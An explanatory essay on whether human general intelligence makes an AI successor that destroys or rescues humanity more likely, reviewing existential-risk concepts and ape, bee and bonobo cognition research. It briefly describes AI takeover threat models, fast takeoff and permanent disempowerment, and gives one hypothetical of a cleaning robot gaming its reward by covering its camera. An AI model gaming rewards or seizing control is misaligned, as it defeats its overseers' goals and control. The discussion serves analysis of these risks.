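# Human intelligence and the prospect of an artificial successor that destroys or saves the species

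## What is being asked, and in which ways could human distinctiveness matter?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have more of it than any other known species, and most explanations of their dominance on Earth begin there. The human population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion today. Bats steer by echoes and migratory birds navigate across continents, but each of those skills serves one kind of task, whereas people have used the same minds to farm, eradicate smallpox and leave the planet. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) sets out this standard account before asking whether general intelligence is good for a species in the long run.

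Humans are now trying to reproduce their intelligence in machines. Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests that artificial intelligence (AI) unsettles people more than other technologies do because its makers want a machine that can think, and thinking is central to how humans see themselves. Müller also mentions a more basic fear, that AI may end human control of Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) about that possibility. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends more on human decisions than on anything gorillas do. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book argues that if machines come to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way. But humans, unlike gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move.

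A machine powerful enough to destroy the human species might also be powerful enough to save it. The question is whether whatever is distinctive about human thinking makes either outcome more or less likely.

### The terms

A chess program's skill is the stock example of an ability that is not general. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not use its skill for anything but chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. A person can do both, and can then learn to drive or to read an X-ray. Generality comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat it as a capacity to use information to reach many different goals under many different conditions. By that definition, apes presumably have some generality, and humans fail in most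 possible environments, including the deep sea and interstellar space.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a definition that would not take humans as its yardstick at all. They had practical reasons. People once regarded feats of memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of human intelligence, and machines now find them trivial. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, which is little use if some machines perform many orders of magnitude better than others. Their one-sentence version, in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is a sum:

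Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter call this sum the agent's universal intelligence, its ability to do well across all computable environments. Every agent gets a score, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, has the highest. No finite system, humans included, does well in every environment.

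Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such scale is more than one arbitrary composite among many. An equally plausible way of sorting and weighting the tasks could rank the same minds in a different order. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman skill at some things with errors that few people would make. Their argument is a good objection to statements like "the machine is now 90% as intelligent as a human". It is a weaker objection to the idea of a machine that outstrips humans, because a mind that is better at nearly everything ranks higher under nearly any weighting.

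A superintelligence is usually defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all areas of thought. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these areas. It leaves open whether a superintelligence would run on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are worse than individuals at some tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

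Humans might differ from other animals in kind or in degree. Two creatures differ in kind when one has an ability that the other lacks. Some fish, for example, can sense electric fields in the water, and humans cannot. Two creatures differ in degree when both have an ability but one has more of it. Cheetahs and people can both run, but cheetahs run faster. People were arguing about which of these describes human thinking long before computers existed.

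From here on, "successor" means a set of artificial minds that replace humans as the most capable agents on Earth, whether or not humans survive. This includes machines that run the laboratories, firms and armies while people live comfortably, as well as machines that carry on after people have died out. A very large number of systems slightly more capable than people might be enough, even if none were superintelligent individually.

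Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its makers or humanity intend. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever its camera shows no dirt may learn to cover the camera, which would make it misaligned but not hostile. The definition is ambiguous when the makers' intentions differ from humanity's. A system that faithfully served the tyrant who made it would match its maker's intentions but nobody else's.

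An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because survivors of the first could still have a future that might last a billion years. Bostrom also counts the risk that civilisation collapses and never recovers, or that it reaches the height of its technology in some irreparably bad form.

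### What "destroys or saves" runs together

Extinction is the clearest outcome and the hardest to prove. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. They point out that an argument for extinction has to explain more than how a disaster starts. Because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, it must also show why intervention, adaptation and preservation would all fail. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use a broader category of futures in which all or almost all humans die, whether or not a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system intends the killing. Parfit's comparison shows why "almost all" is a different claim from "all". Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that because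 heat death will eventually end the species whatever anybody does, the catastrophe lies in extinction that comes too early.

Humans might also survive without control. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term permanent disempowerment for a situation in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while people stay alive and prosperous. Handing decisions to machines does not amount to this as long as people can take them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control through enough disruption, without any machine gaining it. The paper also summarises earlier work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguished AI systems that actively exercise power over people, systems that undermine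 people's power to get what they want, and systems that play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

Opinions differ on whether survival under permanent machine rule counts as "destroys" or "saves". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big laboratories who expected a hopefully benevolent machine to rule humanity forever. He did not prefer that outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. This is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed speaker. Teslo also writes that many people in San Francisco see yielding control as one of the better outcomes, but she had lived there for only three weeks. Still, the remark shows how a person can see the same future as a disaster or a relief, depending on the alternative they have in mind.

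Rescue means that artificial minds remove some other danger that would have destroyed or crippled humanity. Five speakers make a version of this case in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI into chains of reasoning. They argue that humanity faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that AI can help with problems beyond present human ability, and that AI is therefore more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it. The conclusion does not follow, because an AI that could solve a problem may not be used to solve it, and because the danger that AI removes must be compared with the danger it adds. Bostrom reported that people who had studied total existential risk typically put it at 10–20% for this century, by subjective judgment, and he thought nearly all of it came from human activity. That leaves a lot of risk that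 AI might reduce, but his list of the main sources includes machine intelligence, so the figure does not measure how much danger machines could remove.

Some people would welcome heirs that replace humanity. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition from the news site Vox, in which AI successionists regard artificial intelligence as humanity's rightful heir and want to hand the world over to it, even if humans go extinct. In a NonZero Newsletter (2026) interview, the podcaster Robert Wright asked Dan Faggella, a proponent of the "worthy successor", about topics including the traits of such a successor and whether AI would have any use for people. Torres, a fierce critic of all these ideas, distinguishes machines that simply displace humans from "posthumans", who would be transformed versions of human beings, perhaps as software. Some who want posthumans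 also expect ordinary humans to go on living beside them. Torres finds this implausible because the more capable beings would have no reason to spend resources on the others.

Public statements often blur these possibilities. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace the species. The post does not mention what becomes of the humans.

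The definition of "humanity" can inadvertently settle whether an artificial successor destroys or saves it. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and he argues that a species that changed itself until it was no longer *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily have suffered a catastrophe. Taken literally, his definition would also include machine successors, so whether their replacing us was a catastrophe would depend on whether their future was worth having. Someone who cares about the survival of human beings as such will want a different definition, and no fact about intelligence will settle which of the two to use.

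### Four links

Human distinctiveness could affect these outcomes at four points. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) covers much the same points in its chapters on the paths to superintelligence, its forms, the "kinetics" of an intelligence explosion and the superintelligent will.

An artificial successor could destroy or save humanity only if somebody can build a machine with the equivalent of human general intelligence. If human thinking relied on something that no machine could have, there would be no such successor.

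How far a machine could surpass humans is a separate question. Human intelligence may be near the limit of what any mind can do, in which case a machine could match people and work faster or in greater numbers without understanding much that they could not. Or it may be far below that limit, at whatever level evolution had reached when one ape began to build civilisations. The gorilla comparison depends on the second possibility.

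Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could be slow or fast. A fast takeoff would leave little time to notice a mistake and correct it. The classic argument that takeoff would be fast comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading figures in the industry say machines are starting to speed up their own development. Their claim concerns AI research and involves no theory of human uniqueness, but people who argue about takeoff often appeal to how suddenly humans pulled away from other apes.

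The last question is how the machine would treat people. Oxford University Press wrote in its description of Bostrom's book that humanity's survival would depend on the superintelligence's goals. Here the origin of human concerns may matter more than human intelligence. If people care about one another because of their peculiar history as social apes, a machine without that history might not care at all, or it might pick up some of the same concerns from the human writing used to train it.

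### One fact that pushes both ways

If the human brain is an enlarged ape brain, with more of the same parts, then evolution needed no new mechanism to get from an ape's mind to a human one, and engineers who could build something like an ape's mind might reach a human one by enlarging it. The evidence on whether the human brain is like this, and on how much culture added, comes later.

Bostrom's 1998 paper gives the opposite case. It lists what a brain-like machine would need: enough computing power, the right learning rules, a stream of sensory input, and a suitable starting structure. The starting structure worried Bostrom most. If each human mental function depended on its own hopelessly complicated inborn wiring, which evolution had taken aeons to assemble, human-level AI could prove unexpectedly hard to build, though he thought the evidence suggested otherwise. The optimistic inference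 also has a gap, because an enlarged ape brain is simple only relative to an ape brain. If the wiring that humans share with apes is itself hopelessly complicated, the ease of the last step does not help an engineer who cannot reproduce that wiring.

Leave that gap aside, and say that the enlarged-ape account does make artificial minds easier to build. It then raises the chance of a harmful successor, and it raises the chance of a helpful one by the same proportion. With invented numbers: someone puts the chance of a successor this century at 40%, and thinks that any successor would have one chance in four of destroying humanity and one in four of rescuing it from some other disaster. That makes 10% for each. She becomes convinced of the enlarged-ape account and doubles the 40% to 80%. Destruction and rescue both go to 20%, and the chance that humans face their other dangers without a successor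 drops from 60% to 20%. In general,

P(destruction) = P(successor) × P(destruction, given a successor)

and the same holds for rescue. A fact that changes only the first factor cannot tip the balance between the two. To do that, it has to change the second factor, for instance by making takeoff so fast that nobody has time to get alignment right. The enlarged-ape account might do this as well, if it means that a modest increase in size can produce a huge increase in ability. Whether it does mean that is one of the main disputes about the gap between apes and humans.

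So the question is how likely each outcome is, given a particular account of human minds. That is easier to answer than whether AI will destroy humanity, which also depends on politics, money and luck. It also separates disagreements about human minds from disagreements about what follows from them for AI, which people tend to mix up. One person may think that language gave humans a power different in kind from anything in other animals, and another that humans are apes with more neurons. They could agree on what follows from each view and still estimate the danger very differently, because they disagree about which view is true.

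## How do human minds differ from those of other animals?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the mental difference between humans and other animals, though immense, is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". To illustrate its size, he imagined an ape that could judge its own abilities dispassionately. The ape would admit that it could plot to plunder a garden and break nuts with stones, but that it could not shape a stone into a tool, do mathematics or metaphysics, or conceive of using definite sounds for definite ideas. Darwin argued that memory, curiosity, imitation and reason all occur in other animals, in rudimentary and sometimes in well-developed forms. If abstraction and self-consciousness were peculiar to humans, he suggested, they might be by-products of other advanced faculties, and mainly of the long use of language.

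Darwin argued against naturalists who put humans in a kingdom of their own, separate from animals and plants. He thought an ant and a scale insect differ more in their mental powers than a human and the highest mammal do, yet both are undoubtedly insects. This is a sound argument about classification, but it does not settle whether humans have some ability that apes lack altogether, because two animals can belong to the same class and still differ in that way.

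### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin's mistake* that apes lack such an ability. They accepted evolution and the cleverness of animals, and thought that many species learn about relations they can perceive, such as one object looking the same as another, but that only humans compare the relations themselves. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues thought this ability was necessary for most of what seems peculiar to people, including grammar, explanations by hidden causes and reasoning about what others believe.

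Psychologists often use a matching task to test whether animals can compare relations. The animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and must choose between BB and CD. The right answer is BB, because its two shapes are also identical. If the animal sees EF, it must choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more shapes in each display. That looks like good evidence that animals can compare relations.

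Penn and colleagues thought there was a cheaper way to pass. An animal could gauge how much variety each display contains and pick the one whose variety matches. Information theory measures variety as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the display that the i-th kind of shape takes up. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4, while for two icons the values are 0 and 1. An animal that relied on variety would therefore struggle to recognise "different" with only two icons, but would have no extra trouble with "same". Fagot and colleagues had already trained two baboons and two people on 16-icon displays and then cut the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before, but the baboons did so only on "same" trials and fell to chance on "different" ones. We cannot learn much about baboons in general from two animals,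 but the variety account predicts this lopsided pattern.

Another group of baboons had learned to judge by sight whether two objects were the same. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials to learn a version in which two objects counted as the same if both were food or neither was. Penn and colleagues took this to mean that the baboons had no general idea of sameness to carry over from one task to the other.

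The best evidence that another animal can reason by analogy came from a single chimpanzee, Sarah, whose trainers had taught her to use plastic tokens. In 1981 researchers reported that she could recognise that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. When others retested her on analogies between geometric figures, they found that she was counting how many features had changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling, because each involved two changes. Nobody has repeated the padlock result, with Sarah or any other animal.

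The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper alongside replies from other researchers. Gentner and Christie pointed out that of the five chimpanzees given one version of the matching task with pairs of shapes, only the four with earlier training in symbols had passed. Three-year-old children choose at random on the same test but do far better if the experimenter gives them a word for the pairs, such as "double". Gentner and Christie concluded that language and culture turn a graded difference between humans and apes into a large one. Penn and colleagues agreed that children need the right surroundings, but replied that even the most intensively trained animal falls far short of an ordinary child, so something in the human brain must be different from the start.

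Emery and Clayton, who study crows and jays, complained that in experiments comparing people with other animals, people usually get spoken instructions and animals do not. They also described scrub-jays that re-hid their food if another bird had watched them hide it, but only if the jays had stolen food in the past. Emery and Clayton thought the jays were projecting their own experience of theft onto the watcher. Penn and colleagues answered that stealing might simply have changed how much the jays cared about hiding food. Either explanation could be right, and the experiment does not show which.

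The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez made a more damaging complaint, that the hypothesis only described human thinking in new words. The linguist Derek Bickerton compared it to the explanation given by a doctor in Molière, that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive property". Penn and colleagues offered a computer model of how a brain might compare relations, but they could not say why one ape acquired the ability and its relatives did not. Without that explanation, an engineer can learn very little from the hypothesis about how hard the ability would be to build.

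Part of the quarrel was about words. Gordon Burghardt revived a distinction made by the philosopher Mortimer Adler. Water, for example, cools smoothly and then turns to ice, which is a different kind of thing from a liquid. Burghardt suspected that Penn and colleagues believed something similar about brains, and their reply came close to saying so. They wrote that all brains approximate to some degree a system that combines symbols by rules, and that the human brain's closer approximation produces a different kind of reasoning. This is a threshold effect, in which a small, smooth change in a cause produces a very large change in the outcome once the cause passes a critical value. By the end of the exchange, Penn and colleagues claimed that their view was nearer to Darwin's than the views of many of their contemporaries.

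Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, gave a different reason for caution. He argued that the gap looks like a clean break because every closely related hominid has died out. If several of them were still alive, their minds might be intermediate between those of chimpanzees and people. The human ability is still real, but because these relatives are extinct, comparing living species cannot show how abruptly it arose.

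### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Most of these experiments gave one task to a few animals. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia, where people had looked after them. None of the participants had seen the tests before. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days.

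The experiment tested two competing explanations for why humans outperform other apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every sort of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans do better mainly because they learn better from one another. It predicts that young children will beat apes on social tasks and match them on the rest. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers because children that age have been talking for about a year but are still years away from reading and arithmetic lessons.

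Ten tasks concerned the physical world. They included following a reward as an experimenter moved it, choosing the larger of two quantities, and pulling in an object with a stick. The other six were social. Participants had to copy a solution, understand a hint about where a reward was, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The last two tested what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others see, want and believe.

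| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The total scores fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis closely, but the individual tasks fit it less well. On causality, the children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks, such as using a rattling noise to find a hidden reward (85% to 61%). The two groups had similar overall causality scores only because the children did so badly at the fourth task, using a stick, which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children managed. Without this task, which had only one trial, the children average about 80% on causality and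 the chimpanzees about 63%. Guessing could also earn points on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which probably narrowed the gap between the children's and chimpanzees' physical scores.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that the children outperformed the apes on causality. They wrote that humans might be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. Penn and colleagues included a similar ability among those they thought only humans had. So the experiment counts against the idea that toddlers are better than apes at everything, but it does not show that their advantage is purely social.

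The obvious criticism is that humans designed and gave the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. R. Allen Gardner added that the experimenters sat in full view and could have given hints unintentionally. He recalled Basso, a chimpanzee in the Frankfurt zoo, who seemed to do arithmetic until a psychologist noticed that she was picking whichever card her keeper looked at. Gardner also objected to comparing children from comfortable homes with captive apes.

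Herrmann and colleagues answered that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or an ape. They had also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness did not predict anyone's social score. This makes it unlikely that the apes failed out of fear, but chimpanzees may still not see a human as worth copying. When participants had to point to a cup to get a person to hand over the reward inside, the apes scored 74% and the children 72%. The criticism therefore applies most to the social learning score, where children copied a human's solution 86% of the time and chimpanzees 10%.

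Tomasello and Moll (2010) later reported that the scores contained no general factor, meaning that individuals who did well on some tasks did not tend to do well on all the others. They thought this ruled out the idea that humans are apes with more "cerebral horsepower". That inference is weaker than it seems, because such correlations describe differences between individuals. Larger brains could improve the performance of a whole species without producing any such correlation within it. These tests cannot show whether larger brains improved human performance.

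### The chimpanzee who beat the students

One well-known experiment seems to show apes outperforming humans. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in scattered positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. A random guess had a 1 in 120 chance of being right. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, nine university students got about 80% right, and so did a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students dropped to 40%, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*, while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

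Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have better working memory for numerals than adult humans do. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. But Ayumu, the best of the six chimpanzees, had practised for many sessions, and the students had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79%. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, who then did substantially better than he had. Two people are enough for this comparison because Ayumu was also selected as the best of a small group. Even his mother, Ai, who had known numerals for longer than any other chimpanzee, did worse than the average student.

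Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* describes a 2022 review that put chimpanzee working memory at about two items, give or take one, roughly the capacity of a four- or five-year-old child. Matsuzawa was unhappy that scientists had trained people to do his test, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quoted him saying that he could not believe it. The claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans still circulates despite the correction. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of whether AI might dominate people as people dominate apes, one participant cites it as a reason to think that culture matters more than raw intelligence. Culture may well matter more, but Matsuzawa's experiment does not support that conclusion.

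### Findings since 2024

Several recent experiments have narrowed the gap between humans and other animals in cumulative culture, in which knowledge and techniques improve over generations until no individual could invent them alone. Many researchers had thought that only humans could learn from others a skill too difficult to discover for themselves.

In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported in *Nature* that bumblebees can learn from one another a skill that none of them worked out alone. They built a puzzle box that a bee could open only by pushing one tab out of the way, for no reward, and then pushing another to reach sugar water. Bees that had access to the box for up to 24 days never worked it out, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. A third of the untrained bees that then watched and fed alongside a demonstrator learned the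 whole sequence without getting a reward for the first step. However, people had invented the solution, and the bees did not improve on it. The experiment does not show how a bee colony could develop such a skill on its own.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues published a similar result for chimpanzees in the same year. They gave two groups, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box and everything needed to work it. After three months no chimpanzee had succeeded. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others picked up the skill. Chimpanzees rarely copied a human in the short test that compared them with toddlers, but they evidently can learn a difficult technique from other chimpanzees when they have time. Most of the animals never learned it, though, and humans again had to introduce the technique. Nobody yet knows why chimpanzees can pass on a hard skill but so rarely improve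 on it.

Bonobos combine their calls in ways that look a little like phrases. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that they had analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobos, noting more than 300 features of the situation in which each call occurred, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They used these to estimate what each call meant, and found four kinds of pair whose meaning was related to the meanings of its parts. In three of the four, one call seemed to modify the other instead of adding to it. In English, a "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer, but "bad dancer" describes how someone dances, not what they are like as a person. The study inferred meanings from circumstances and did not test what listening bonobos understood. The combinations were also only pairs, and it remains unclear why bonobos do not build longer ones out of them, as speakers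 of every human language do.

Also in 2025, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. A chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one of two boxes, chose a box, and then received a clue pointing to the other box. Seeing the food was strong evidence, and hearing something rattle was weak evidence. A rational chooser would combine the clues by multiplying their odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a rattle favours the first box by 2 to 1 and a glimpse of food favours the second by 10 to 1. The odds are then 5 to 1 that the food is in the second box, whichever clue came first. An animal that always followed the latest clue would switch regardless of its strength. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. They also took account of evidence that undermined an earlier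 clue, for instance when they learned that a stone had made the noise.

This experiment is harder to dismiss than the matching task, because the chimpanzees seemed to be judging the evidence itself. But someone sympathetic to Penn and colleagues could say that the chimpanzees were comparing two feelings of confidence, much as the baboons may have compared two amounts of variety. All the evidence also concerned where some food was, so the experiment does not show whether a chimpanzee could weigh reasons for a belief about something it could never see or hear.

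### Which abilities look absent, and which look weaker

Many abilities that people once thought were uniquely human now look like matters of degree. Other animals can hold a few items in mind, compare quantities, learn by watching, follow a gaze and revise a mistaken belief, though less well than human adults. In the 2007 tests, chimpanzees beat toddlers at tracking rewards that had changed places (70% to 57%). Hooded crows can learn the order of five coloured cards and use it to choose between two that they have never seen together. Penn and colleagues accepted that result but doubted that the crows understood the logic behind it.

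The evidence that chimpanzees can draw analogies between things that look nothing alike still rests on Sarah's success, which no one has repeated. The evidence that they can use maps and models is similarly limited. Kuhlmeier and Boysen let seven chimpanzees watch someone hide a tiny drink can in a scale model of a room, then look for the real can in the real room. Six did better than chance when each hiding place looked different, but only two did when the places looked identical and the chimpanzees had to rely on position. Those two could have memorized the positions, which never changed between trials. Children usually solve the version with identical hiding places by the age of five.

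Other animals also seem to lack grammar in the full sense. Tamarin monkeys notice when a string of syllables breaks a repeating pattern, but Penn and colleagues knew of no animal that had learned a rule about roles, such as the one that gives "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" different meanings. The nearest exception is a dolphin called Akeakamai. Herman and colleagues taught her three-gesture instructions, including some to carry one object to another, and she then obeyed four- and five-gesture instructions on the first attempt. However, people designed this gestural language, and no wild dolphin is known to use anything like it.

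The case that other animals lack a human ability is strongest for improving techniques over many generations. The bees and chimpanzees in the 2024 studies met one condition for this, since they learned a skill they could not invent, but neither group improved on it. Even this conclusion is provisional. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, argued that nobody yet knew which early experiences lead human children to relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might do better. Earlier claims that animals lack an ability have also proved wrong. Darwin imagined an ape admitting that it could never make a tool, but chimpanzees turned out to make them.

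## What gave humans their advantage: larger brains, language or culture?

Among apes, only the human line is known to have developed grammar, as well as techniques that improve over many generations. Researchers usually attribute this to larger brains, to a change that made language possible, or to a talent for learning from other people. More than one explanation could be right, and each development could have encouraged the others.

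Any explanation of humans' advantage has to fit the timing. Klotz dates *Homo sapiens* to roughly 300,000 years ago and the first clear signs of symbolic thought to about 77,000 years ago. Nobody farmed until about 12,000 years ago. So for more than 95% of the species' history, people with brains about as large as ours lived by hunting and gathering.

### Larger brains

For decades textbooks gave the number of neurons in the human brain as 100 billion. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for the original count and found that nobody had made one. BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* describes how she dissolves a brain into a soup and counts the nuclei of the neurons. Her group arrived at about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer responsible for much of language and planning.

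These figures are less precise than they look, because the estimate of 86 billion neurons came from only four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned whether anyone knows the true number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the estimate. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had about twice as many as others.

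Herculano-Houzel's comparisons between species matter more here than the exact neuron count. In rodents, species with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a tenfold increase in number makes the brain about 35 times heavier. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, so the brain becomes only about 11 times heavier. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms, while a primate would need one about as heavy as a human's. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that humans also have the expected proportion of neurons in the cortex, and that some other primates have a higher one. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain".

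This would explain why elephants do not outthink people, although their brains are about three times as large. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex. The long-finned pilot whale is harder to explain. Also in 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues used a different counting method and estimated that it has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. If that is right, having many cortical neurons is not enough by itself to produce a mind like ours.

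Neuron counts in other primates raise a similar doubt about brain size. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* gives about 1.7 billion cortical neurons for macaques, 8 billion for chimpanzees and 16.3 billion for humans. Chimpanzees have nearly five times as many as macaques, and humans only twice as many as chimpanzees, yet the smaller proportional increase went with the larger change in what the animals could do. If brain size alone explains the human advantage, there must be a threshold effect somewhere between 8 and 16 billion neurons. Otherwise, the extra neurons must have made something else possible, which would also be part of the explanation.

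Some genes that only humans have affect the number of neurons and the connections between them. Several of these genes arose when a stretch of DNA was duplicated by accident and the copy took on a new role. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, extra *NOTCH2NL* genes cause the cells that produce neurons to multiply in the developing mouse cortex. When researchers disabled two of these genes in lab-grown human brain tissue, the cells turned into neurons too early. Another human gene, *SRGAP2C*, affects the connections between neurons more than the number of neurons. It makes the connections mature more slowly and increases their density. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* puts the human neocortex at three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If it has only twice as many neurons, there is more room for connections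 between them.

These changes do not make the human brain a new design. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* concludes that the *NOTCH2NL* family probably also expanded independently in chimpanzees and gorillas. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* notes that human-specific genes cannot explain why chimpanzees have so many more neurons than macaques, so a primate cortex can evidently grow much larger without them.

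A large brain needs a lot of energy, however. Ours makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argued in 2012 that a great ape living on raw food does not have enough hours in the day to eat what a brain like ours needs, and that cooking removed the limit. If so, the larger brain depended on a technique that people had to learn.

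### Language

The best-known argument that language began suddenly comes from *Why Only Us* (2016), by the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky. They think the core of language is a single operation called Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be merged. A speaker can merge "the" with "apples", merge the result with "ate", and continue without limit. The resulting sentences have a nested structure. In "instinctively, birds that fly swim", "instinctively" goes with "swim" although "fly" is nearer, because "fly" is inside a smaller unit, "birds that fly".

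Berwick and Chomsky argue that sometime between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, a slight rewiring of the brain gave one person in Africa Merge, the ability to combine concepts and then combine the results. On their account, the person's descendants inherited Merge, which at first helped them think, and they attached sounds to their thoughts later. The main argument for a single step is that Merge seems to have no partial form, because a mind either can combine the results of its earlier combinations or cannot.

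Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that language evolved gradually, like the eye. A few words with no grammar are useful, as two-year-olds show, and a little grammar makes them more useful. Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx (2019) attacked the argument that Merge has no halfway form and so must have come from a single mutation. An operation that a linguist can define in one line may still have required many changes in the brain, just as upright walking is simple to describe but need not have come from one mutation.

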